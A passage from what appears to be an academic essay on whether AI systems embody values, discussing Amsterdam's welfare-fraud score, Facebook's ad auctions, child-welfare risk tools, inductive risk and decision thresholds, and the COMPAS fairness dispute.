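The third condition is that nothing else reasonably justifies the input. Suppose the two versions find faulty applications equally well, no law makes nationality relevant, and the version with nationality still gives foreigners higher scores. The input then only exposes foreigners to more investigations, so under the principle the score embodies a preference for investigating them. This holds even if nobody meant any harm and nationality was included simply because it was a column in the database, since that explains the input but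 doesn't justify it.

If entitlement to a benefit depends on residence status, the city may need to know an applicant's nationality to apply the right legal rules. That would justify using nationality to check eligibility, but not treating foreign nationality as a sign of fraud.

The hard case is when nationality makes the score more accurate, which could easily happen. Smart Check's figures implied a higher base rate of "investigation worthy" cases among non-Dutch applicants, so nationality would probably have helped to predict the label. An official could argue that using nationality is justified because it catches more faulty applications with the same number of investigations.

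A critic could reply that the labels partly record whom caseworkers used to suspect. Evidence can help resolve that objection, for instance if the city investigates a random sample of applications under strict rules. But the critic could also object that nobody should face a home visit because of what other people with the same passport did, however accurate the prediction. No test of the model can settle that, because whether accuracy is a *reasonable* justification here is a moral question. That question must be answered before the principle can be used to decide whether the score embodies a value. Two people who know all the facts about the score could therefore apply the principle correctly and reach opposite results, so it does not meet Pitt's demand for values that anyone could find by inspecting the artefact.

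The principle also can't show that a system is free of values. Miller calls it a sufficient condition, so a feature that doesn't meet it may still embody a value. If the city replaced nationality with the number of registered addresses, it could point to an obvious link between that number and fraud. The principle would then not apply, even if the new score flagged just as many foreigners, so an official could use such an input to discriminate quietly.

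### Values that nobody intended

Many complaints about AI concern systems whose makers meant no harm. In 2009 a widely watched video showed an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Colour film had a similar problem. Its pigments suited light skin, and developers calibrated the colours with a photograph of a white woman. Miller thinks such products can reveal their makers' unspoken assumptions about whose needs matter, but he admits that the principle does not cover them.

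Van de Poel's account doesn't count unintended effects as embodied values, because it requires designers to have intended the value. Take a recommender system that nobody designed to spread falsehoods but that regularly does. Van de Poel would say that the system fails to embody truthfulness, not that it embodies untruth, and that its designers have a duty to fix it once the pattern is clear. The practical advice is the same either way, but on this account designers who never look for harm can truthfully keep saying that their product embodies no bad values.

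Heyndels's account can better accommodate unintended harm. Heyndels argues that Pitt wrongly treats artefacts as mere physical objects, as if a bridge were only bricks and their weight. We can't describe an artefact properly without saying what it is for, which is why we can call something a bad hammer but not a bad stone. Researchers can discover an artefact's function empirically, as when historians argued from evidence about what Moses's bridges were for, and once we know the function, we can judge it morally.

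Some functions are unintended. Heyndels counts any contribution a thing makes to a larger system as a function. A camera that fails on dark skin contributes to racial inequality and so goes against fairness, whatever its makers wanted. The makers may still be to blame if they should have known. This definition covers the HP camera, but it may be too broad, since Heyndels admits that it gives even a water bottle a function in the global economy. We need a further test for which contributions count, probably one based partly on how serious and regular the harm is.

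Values are harder still to find in features that a model learns. Amsterdam's designers chose 15 inputs, but training determined how much each one counted. In Heyndels's comparison with biology, a heart has the function of pumping blood, though nobody intended it, because pumping blood is why hearts exist. Similarly, a learned weight is there because it helped the model to predict the labels, which suggests that its function is to predict "investigation worthy", though nobody gave it that function. Any harm to foreigners is then a side effect. To find a value in that side effect, a critic has to look at the choices around the training, such as who picked the label and which errors the city checked for.

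Those checks can also make keeping an unintended gap a deliberate choice. Nobody had chosen the gap between nationalities in Smart Check's errors, but once officials had seen the figures, they would have had to defend a decision to keep that version. A city can at least ask what justifies each of Smart Check's 15 inputs. Nobody can do that for each of the billions of learned weights in a large language model, so its developers can only justify what the model does and how they trained it.

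## The case that values lie in the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, argue that values belong to the whole sociotechnical system, which is the software together with the people, rules and organisations through which it has effects. They think the dispute between Pitt, who finds no values in a finished object, and Miller and van de Poel, who find some, is too narrow because both sides look only at the object. They agree with Pitt that there are no values in code, but they don't conclude that AI is neutral.

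### Why code is the wrong place to look

Johnson and Verdicchio think it is a mistake to picture designers inserting values into software like components. They define a value as something that a person or group considers important, and people keep reinterpreting their values. For example, respect for persons had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to take it to mean that doctors need patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. Code is a string of 0s and 1s, and that is a different kind of thing from an idea whose meaning people still argue about.

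They say the same about gender. A programmer may let 0 stand for male and 1 for female, but the digits mean this only because people agree on it. The agreement can also leave people out, since a field limited to those two numbers has none for someone who is neither male nor female.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows why Johnson and Verdicchio include users in the system. Tay learned from the messages people sent it on Twitter, and in less than a day trolls had taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Johnson and Verdicchio are willing to call Tay racist, as long as "Tay" includes the people it learned from. They add that Tay changed what people mean by racism by giving them a new example of it. Scholars call this two-way influence between technology and society co-production.

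Johnson and Verdicchio's hardest case for the embedding view is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, whose designers meant it to protect Israeli lives. They ask whether the software would lose that value if Hamas found a tactic that got missiles through, even though nobody had changed the code. Van de Poel's distinction between embodied and realised values offers an answer. A sea dike that fails in an unusually high storm still embodies safety, even though it didn't realise that value.

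The argument that code and values are different kinds of thing may also rule out too much. Ink and legal duties are different kinds of thing too, yet nobody is confused when people say that a statute contains duties. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that the duties depend on courts and citizens who read the ink in a certain way. They accept that engineers may describe some lines of code as "defending Israeli lives" if it helps them work, but they worry that such talk misleads the public into thinking that better code will solve the problem. That worry is partly a claim about causes, so evidence can help to settle it.

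### An advertisement that fewer women saw

Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is a Facebook field test from *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019). Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about science, technology, engineering and mathematics careers that advertised in 191 countries. The website asked Facebook to show the same advertisement to men and women over 18 and offered the same maximum price per click for both, at first $0.20. Over 20% more men than women saw it. The gap was especially large in the prime working years. Among people aged 25 to 34, Facebook showed the advertisement 662,996 times to men and 495,996 times to women.

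Women clicked on the advertisement more often than men when they saw it (0.167% of the time against 0.131%), which is evidence against the explanation that the algorithm had learned that women weren't interested. Women were also more active on Facebook than men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached did not vary reliably with women's education or employment in each country.

Lambrecht and Tucker favour an explanation based on how Facebook sells advertising space. When someone opens a page, Facebook holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, and adjusts their bids for how likely the person is to click. Facebook's suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men. Shops may bid more for women because women are more likely to buy. In one retailer's data, women who clicked on an advertisement were more likely than men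 to put the product in their cart. A careers website that bids the same amount for everyone will then lose more of the auctions for women. Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't observe the auctions, so they call this account "suggestive rather than conclusive". In smaller tests, Google, Instagram and Twitter also showed the advertisement to men more often, though on Instagram men were also more likely to click.

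If this explanation is right, women could have missed information about careers without anyone intending it. The website's advert was meant for both sexes, the shops wanted customers, and the algorithm kept advertisers' costs down. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing the code would not have helped regulators foresee the result, because they would have seen only an algorithm that minimises costs.

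Still, people design the auction. Facebook chose to make a careers website compete with shops for the same viewers, and Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms could let advertisers spread an advertisement evenly across groups, which would be a change to the software. But when the two researchers tried to balance the numbers themselves by running separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the advertisement, citing American law against employment discrimination. So the remedy may require a change in legal guidance as well as new code. This supports Johnson and Verdicchio's more moderate claim that redesign can help but has to involve much more than re-coding.

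### Classifications that harden into records

A classification can last for decades once institutions have built their forms and records around it. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied several classifications, including the racial categories of apartheid South Africa.

South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to record every resident's race in a national register. Other laws then used race to determine where people could live and whom they could marry. Yet the Act defined a white person partly by appearance and partly by whether others generally accepted them as white. Bowker and Star argue that officials classified people sometimes by fixed criteria and sometimes by their resemblance to a typical member of a group. This let those in power use whichever method suited them.

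People who fitted no category well could spend years with their status unresolved. People did what their assigned race allowed them to do, and officials could then treat this as evidence of their race. In 1966 a school expelled ten-year-old Sandra Laing because of how she looked, although both her parents were officially white. The authorities reclassified her as coloured, the regime's term for people of mixed descent, then as white again the following year, after a change in the law gave more weight to parentage. Bowker and Star call the strain on such lives "torque", the twisting that happens when a formal category doesn't match a person's life.

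AI developers can build on categories in much the same way. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) describes Kate Crawford's study of ImageNet, a set of over 14 million labelled images that helped start the current era of AI. Its "person" category had 2,833 subcategories, and one photograph of a young man drinking beer had the label "alcoholic". A model trained on such labels learns a moral judgement as if it were a visible feature like hair colour. Schmer-Galunder, like Johnson and Verdicchio, thinks that values emerge from social practice and that nobody can extract them as fixed properties. But this example fits the embedding view just as well, because anyone can find the judgement by reading the list of labels.

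### The same score in different hands

If values depend on the whole arrangement, similar scores should have different effects in different offices. Child-welfare agencies are a good test because several have given their staff similar tools.

Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. Scores run from 1 to 20, and staff use them alongside other information to decide whether to investigate. In the period researchers studied, staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a removal score of 18 or higher.

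De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Staff investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for reports in the top band. A software fault had also given some families the wrong score. Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Nobody had told staff about the fault, but they could correct for it because they still had the caller's account and the county's records.

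Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. It would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. This comparison may overstate how much the staff reduced the gap, because the county would have investigated more children of both races under the automatic rule, and a stricter cut-off might have produced a smaller gap. The gap before the tool was 7.8 points, so the staff seem mainly to have kept the tool from widening it. It is unclear whether they were also more accurate than the tool, because the finding on accuracy reversed when the county supplied corrected data.

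A more recent study (Rittenhouse 2026), whose co-authors include one of the tool's developers, found that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. Both findings can be true, because a score that would widen a gap if staff followed it might still help them to narrow one.

Even people in the same office use a score differently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that the decisions of less experienced hotline staff followed the score more closely than those of senior staff who had done the job before the tool existed.

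*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of staff meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, about 207 reports, some of which came with a risk score. It found no significant link between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. Staff welcomed scores that matched their own judgment. They usually explained away scores that didn't, for instance by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's past. One staff member called mid-range scores "useless".

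*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 children in another Colorado county. Staff could see a similar score, also from 1 to 20, for a randomly chosen group of the children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower in that group, although staff investigated no more families overall. A broader index of harm was also lower, but only just statistically significant. Staff didn't simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, left them more time to consider what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but the trial didn't test the tool alone.

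The timing of the score may explain part of the difference. Staff in Douglas County looked at it after discussing a report and reaching an initial view, so the score could only confirm or challenge that view. In the trial, staff looked at the score after hearing the allegation and then discussed the case until they all agreed. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the Douglas County recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced.

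Judges' discretion has sometimes made outcomes less fair. Dasha Pruss reports in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) that when Kentucky introduced a risk score as part of bail reform, judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities grew. Judges in Virginia gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score, but their departures from the score also spared young people longer sentences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that Virginia's judges changed their sentencing when the tool arrived but later relied on it less, so the same tool had different effects in the same courts over time. The evidence on judges has limits, however. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a review that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies it covered.

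### Who answers, and what an audit can show

A critic might worry that if values belong to everyone and everything in an arrangement, nobody has to answer for them. An essay in Revista IDEES describes this danger in bureaucracies. When an organisation divides a process into steps, each official is responsible for only one step and can stop noticing what the whole process does.

Courts have tended to put the responsibility on the person who makes the final decision. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. The Kentucky findings show why this safeguard is weak, since judges' discretion there helped to widen the racial gap.

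The whole-system view doesn't have to excuse anyone, because each person can still answer for the part they control and the effects they could have discovered. In the Facebook case, the website could see only an average suggested price for its whole audience unless it looked for more detail. Facebook ran the auctions and had the bids from every industry, so it was in the best position to notice and fix the problem. In Allegheny County, officials answer for the rule about supervisors, the developers for the faulty scores, and staff for the reports they dismiss. Johnson and Verdicchio don't work out how to divide responsibility, but they do say that the task should not be left to engineers and computer scientists.

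An audit of the model alone can overstate or understate disparities. In Allegheny County, it would have suggested a racial gap more than twice as large as the one in staff decisions. In Kentucky, it would have missed disparities that judges added. An audit of Facebook's code might have found nothing wrong. But an audit of outcomes alone can also miss problems. Allegheny's staff partly made up for the faulty scores, so their decisions could have looked reasonable while the software was broken. Researchers measured the errors by recalculating the scores. An auditor therefore needs data on the scores, the decisions and what happened to people afterwards.

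### What design still decides

Defenders of the embedding view can accept this evidence and still argue that design narrows what users do. Allegheny's system let staff dismiss a high-scoring report only with a supervisor's approval, and staff investigated many more such reports after it was introduced. Both Colorado tools showed staff the predicted chance of removal as well as the score, but staff talked only about the score, which the Douglas County screen displayed more prominently. In the trial, the screen also gave most prominence to the highest score of any child in the household. Each of these design choices steers staff towards certain decisions before they discuss a family.

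Johnson and Verdicchio accept that artefacts have features that lead people to attribute values to them. They object to Klenk's claim that affordances are in the artefact, because a knife affords cutting only to someone who can hold it. That is true, but the knife's shape still matters. Chemists call solubility a property of sugar even though sugar dissolves only when there is water. An embedding theorist can likewise say that a tool has a built-in tendency to favour some outcomes, which appears only when people use it. The two sides would then agree about what the Allegheny tool does and disagree mainly about whether to call that tendency a value.

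Less experienced staff follow Allegheny's score more closely, so its designers may gain influence over decisions as senior staff leave, even if nobody changes the software.

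## Could a perfect engineer avoid value judgements?

Amsterdam could have collected better labels, checked for more kinds of error and set its threshold more carefully. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (not the Johnson who wrote with Verdicchio) examines whether a good enough engineer could keep values out of software by avoiding such shortcomings. Johnson imagines a superhuman engineer who feels no commercial pressure and has no selfish aims. Nearly everyone agrees that values affect which problems people choose to work on, so Johnson asks only about inference, the step from known cases to new ones. If even the superhuman engineer needs values there, no system can be neutral in the sense of using only epistemic values.

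### Why data are not enough

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as automated induction, which means reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions. Any finite set of cases fits more than one general conclusion, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose a city's files contain forty applications from people with four or more registered addresses, and all forty were faulty. The files fit the conclusion that having many addresses is a sign of a faulty application. If all forty applicants happened to be tenants, the files fit equally well the conclusion that this is true only of tenants. They also fit the conclusion that it was true only until last year. More files would rule out some alternatives but never all of them.

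The engineer could assume that the future will resemble the past. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we can't justify this assumption by its past success without arguing in a circle. The assumption also doesn't help much, as Nelson Goodman later showed, because the future can resemble the past in many ways. All but the last of the conclusions about addresses are based on past patterns continuing, yet they still differ about homeowners. So the engineer has to assume something more specific, for example by choosing a type of model or deciding which features to include. Johnson calls such assumptions canons of inference.

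Few philosophers dispute this, but they disagree about what kinds of assumptions the engineer needs. Thomas Kuhn listed five standards for choosing between scientific theories: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Under the value-free ideal, scientists may use epistemic values like these to decide what to believe, but not moral, social or political ones. The superhuman engineer would presumably follow the same rule.

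### Can epistemic and social values be separated?

Johnson doubts that anyone can follow it, and draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who proposed a rival to Kuhn's list of standards. Kuhn wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted ones, but Longino's list includes novelty. Someone who thinks accepted theories have helped to hide women's oppression has a reason to prefer novelty, while someone content with those theories has a reason to prefer consistency.

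One of the two arguments Johnson finds here is about justification. An engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one can be asked why simplicity matters in this case, and the answer will probably depend on what the system is for. Defending epistemic values by appealing only to other epistemic values would be as circular as defending induction by its past success.

The other argument is that an apparently epistemic value can take on the social values of its surroundings. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not considered that women's bodies generally process the drug differently. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, which left many unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson thinks the trial researchers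 treated the male body as standard because this was simpler, and that their preference for simplicity brought a social hierarchy into the science.

The Ambien case supports a weaker conclusion than Johnson draws from it. The assumption that one dose suits everybody was simple but false, and a trial that compared men with women could have shown this. A researcher who cared only about the truth had a good reason to make that comparison. Social values may explain why the error took two decades to correct. If so, they influence which errors people look for, but it doesn't follow that simplicity is itself a social value.

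### Sterkenburg's reply

In *Values in Machine Learning* (revised December 2025), Tom Sterkenburg argues that Johnson moves too quickly from underdetermination to social values. Sterkenburg borrows the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between motivating reasons, for which somebody actually does something, and justifying reasons, which count in favour of doing it. Ward's example is a politician who owns a nursing-home company and votes for more generous healthcare for the elderly. The politician's motivating reason is profit, but the politician can also cite old people's need for better care as a justifying reason.

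The same distinction applies to engineers. A city might choose a simple model because it is cheap, even though the best justification is that a complicated model trained on only 3,400 past cases would pick up accidental patterns. Discovering the city's motive doesn't show that the choice lacks an epistemic justification. And if values were merely among the causes of the choice, they make the system value-laden only in what Pitt calls the trivial sense.

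Sterkenburg finds better justifications in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from examples works. A standard way to train a classifier is to choose, from a set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training cases. Suppose that the training cases and the new cases are independent random draws from the same source, and that the set of candidates is not too rich. Then for any margin ε and any small probability δ, some number of training cases is enough to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's error rate on new cases is within ε of the lowest in the set. The guarantee holds whatever the source is like. It also gives an epistemic reason to keep the set of models simple, one that doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

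The guarantee has a limit, since the best model in the set may still be bad. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method works well in every possible situation. The philosopher Ravit Dotan has argued from them that we can't choose a model on accuracy alone, and that non-epistemic values are natural candidates to guide the choice. Sterkenburg replies that knowledge of the subject can help to guide it. For example, in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from zip codes on American mail. They designed it to look for the same small features all over the image, because they believed that a feature that helps to identify a digit in one place would probably help elsewhere. If a sceptic insists that nothing can ultimately justify such an assumption, then moral values can't justify it either.

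But Sterkenburg concludes that non-epistemic judgements inevitably come in when people turn epistemic reasons into working systems. LeCun's team couldn't directly minimise the number of misread digits, because the mathematics was intractable, so they minimised a more convenient measure of error. They also had to choose the network's starting values, and the evidence didn't determine which ones. Even the theory assumes independent random draws partly because this makes the proofs easier. Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical convenience belongs with moral and social values.

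Sterkenburg is right that underdetermination doesn't by itself show that learning needs moral values. Many of the compromises in the digit example come from limited computing power, which a superhuman engineer might not face. But even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. A misread first digit can send a letter to the wrong part of the country, while a misread last digit may send it only to a neighbouring post office. Treating all mistakes as equally bad is also a decision about how much they matter. This leads to the argument from inductive risk, which Sterkenburg doesn't try to answer. He says it is generally considered the strongest argument against value-free inference.

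### What a mistake costs

Inductive risk is the chance of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, scientists have to decide when it is strong enough, and that their decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson applies the point to software that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% is inconvenient but acceptable if the software switches on office lights, but it would be disastrous in a self-driving car that has to avoid pedestrians.

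The same reasoning gives a formula for the threshold of a fraud score. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a model estimates that an application has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. Let C_FN be the cost of missing a fraud (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of investigating an honest applicant (a false positive), and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the city flags the application, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because flagging is a mistake only if the applicant is honest. If the city leaves the application alone, its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. So flagging is cheaper when

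*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed fraud costs 5,000 euros and a wrongful investigation costs 1,000 euros, the threshold for investigating is 1,000/6,000, or about 0.17. If a wrongful investigation costs 20,000 euros instead, the threshold is 20,000/25,000, or 0.80. A city using the first figure would investigate an applicant with a 50% chance of fraud and a city using the second would not, even if both used the same model and agreed about every fact. Accountants may be able to estimate the cost of a missed fraud. But the cost of a wrongful investigation includes an honest person's fear and embarrassment, and nobody can work out how many euros those are worth from more data about fraud.

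An engineer can't avoid the question by ignoring how bad each kind of error is. The default threshold in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, is 0.5, which its documentation describes as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains that 0.5 is the best threshold when both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who leaves the default in place therefore treats a missed fraud and a wrongful investigation as equally bad.

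Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 shows how a technical error can change the value judgement. If the score were the true probability that a case was worth investigating, a threshold of 0.56 would imply that a wrongful investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case. But cases worth investigating were much rarer among beneficiaries (about 7%) than in the training data (more than half). If nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a true probability of at most about 9%. Using it as the threshold would mean treating a missed case as at least ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation. Officials who wanted to spare residents needless investigations are unlikely to have intended that.

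The formula also depends on which harms people count. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) uses a model in which every flag has a cost, even a correct one. The city should then flag a case only when *p* is greater than the cost of an investigation divided by the cost of a missed fraud. If an investigation costs 1,000 euros, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.20. If it costs 20,000 euros, the city should never investigate, because it would spend more than the fraud costs. The choice between the two formulas depends partly on whether distress counts as a harm when the applicant did commit fraud, which is a moral question.

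Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove these judgements. In a model from *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025), the system can decide a case either way or pass it to a reviewer, who costs a fixed amount and never makes mistakes. Suppose a review costs 500 euros, a missed fraud 5,000 and a wrongful automatic rejection 20,000. The cheapest policy is to approve applications with a fraud probability below 0.10, reject those above 0.975 and send the rest to the reviewer. Both thresholds depend on the costs the city assigns to missed fraud and wrongful rejection.

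### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

Setting one threshold for everybody doesn't settle how mistakes should be distributed among different groups. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records for the two years after they were scored.

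ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and found the following:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored higher risk, among those not arrested again (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those arrested again (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those scored higher risk (precision) | 63% | 59% |

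ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates, and that a higher-risk score meant about the same for both groups, as the last row suggests. It also objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with Black defendants who were not arrested again three times as likely as white ones to get a high score.

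Both sides had their main figures roughly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why by deriving an identity that holds for any system that flags people:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is a group's base rate, not one person's probability. FPR is the false-positive rate, PPV is the precision and FNR is the miss rate. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

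Suppose a system has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people have the property it predicts. The system correctly flags 300 of them and, because its precision is 0.6, wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, or 40%. In the second group, 200 people have the property. The system correctly flags 120 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, or 10%. Someone without the property is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although 60% of flags are correct in both.

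In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Chouldechova found that equalising the false-positive rates while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested, up from 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be preferable to let precision differ, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. But then two defendants with the same estimated risk could be treated differently because of their race, which critics also consider unfair, as *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) notes. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used the Broward data to compare rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Rules that met common definitions of fairness detained more low-risk people and allowed more violent crime than a rule that considered only public safety.

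*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a similar conflict affects the scores themselves, not only yes-or-no flags. It considers three conditions. A score should be calibrated in each group, meaning that of the people given a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have the predicted property. People who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. Perfect prediction requires records that completely determine what each person will do, and ordinary court files don't, however skilled the engineer. The result also applies to human judges, so it is not an argument for replacing scores with judges.

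Better data might reduce the conflict. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a data-processing mistake had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected precision but had little effect on the false-positive and miss rates. Arrests are also only a proxy for crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the real base rates could be closer together than the recorded ones. An engineer with perfect records might then face less of a conflict, but would still face one unless the real base rates were equal.

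Johnson argues that people on both sides of the COMPAS dispute are really arguing about inductive risk. Those who want equal false-positive rates stress the harm of wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous, while the tool's defenders warn that judges without it might be more biased. Under the threshold rule, everyone should have the same threshold if a wrongful detention is equally bad for everybody and so is a missed offence. But the philosopher Clinton Castro argues that it is already "disproportionately costly to be black" in the American justice system. If that makes a wrongful detention worse for Black defendants, their threshold should be higher under the same rule.

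Sterkenburg would say that a fairness measure is part of the goal, like the choice of target variable, rather than an assumption that helps the engineer draw conclusions from data. That seems right about the logic of learning. But an engineer can't finish a system without a goal, and Sterkenburg admits that setting the goal may be inseparable from designing the learning method. For example, developers can build a fairness measure into the quantity that a model minimises during training.

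### Could engineers just report probabilities?

In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey discussed the idea that scientists might avoid value judgements by reporting how probable hypotheses are, instead of accepting or rejecting them, and letting other people decide what to do. Engineers could likewise supply a probability and leave the threshold to officials. Northpointe's guide for practitioners similarly describes the COMPAS score as a first step and leaves interpretation and planning to staff. Support for value-free science seems to have declined among philosophers since 2000, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), but Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, cite a recent defence of this approach by Gregor Betz.

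This proposal does move an important value judgement from the software supplier to the official who sets the threshold. The official may have to answer to voters or a court, which suppliers usually don't have to do. The two cities in the fraud example could use the same model with thresholds of 0.17 and 0.80, and either could change its threshold later without retraining the model. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that people can adjust the threshold of a calibrated score when the consequences of errors change. A court could also use the same score for a different purpose, such as deciding who gets help to avoid reoffending.

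But calibration doesn't determine which probability a person should get. Suppose 40 of 200 people submitted faulty applications. A model that gives everyone a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated. A second model uses the number of registered addresses to divide the people into two groups of 100, and gives one group a 30% risk and the other a 10% risk. If 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second submitted faulty applications, this model is also perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 17%, the city would investigate all 200 people under the first model and only 100 under the second. The second model distinguishes between applicants, which is an epistemic reason to prefer it. But whether the city should collect the extra information is partly a question about privacy, and the engineer needs an answer before reporting any probabilities.

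Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability also accepts a hypothesis, that this probability is correct. Jeffrey's defenders reply that having a degree of confidence isn't the same as accepting anything. Johnson concedes that this reply may work better for computers than for people, because a computer might come closer to the ideal of updating its confidence by the rules of probability. But those rules only cover how to revise a starting probability in the light of evidence. Somebody has to choose the starting probability, and Sterkenburg notes that for a real system, both practical considerations and beliefs about the subject affect that choice.

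Reporting a probability also doesn't guarantee that someone else will think about the threshold. Most machine-learning programs go on to classify cases, as Johnson points out, and no official is there to decide whether a 3% chance of a pedestrian is enough for a self-driving car to brake. Where officials do decide, a score may still influence them, though the evidence varies. Bail recommendations in Albright's study changed many marginal decisions, while child-welfare staff in Douglas County mostly kept to their own view. An engineer who knows that officials will treat a score as final can foresee some of the harm an error would do.

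Even a general claim about how well prediction works can have such consequences. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge whose results suggested that people's life outcomes are only weakly predictable. Wrongly accepting that conclusion may lead governments to pass up useful tools, while wrongly rejecting it may lead them to waste money on tools that fail the people they are meant to help. Researchers still have to judge how much evidence is enough, even though nobody in this case is setting a threshold for an individual.

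Finally, someone has to choose what a system predicts. Ratti and Russo argue that predicting reoffending favours the view that punishment exists to prevent crime over the view that it should give offenders what they deserve. The argument is strongest for sentencing. A judge who believes that a sentence should depend only on the crime and the offender's guilt would have no use for a reoffending score when sentencing, even if a perfect engineer had produced it. The argument is weaker for tools such as the one American federal probation officers use, which is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score can lead to help rather than a longer sentence.

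## How institutional priorities are found in systems that decide about people

A reoffending score suits some views of punishment better than others, but the officials who buy one seldom say which view they hold, so outsiders have to work out an institution's priorities from the system, its data and its paperwork. Pitt's argument implies that they can't do this from the system itself, because nobody can identify values empirically from an artefact. Researchers, journalists and official inquiries have examined several health and welfare systems closely, and their findings test that claim.

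### Five questions for an auditor

Social scientists often study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call these things constructs and infer them from what they can observe, such as test answers or income. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that people who build computer systems often do the same without noticing, and that many of the harms people blame on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its measurement.

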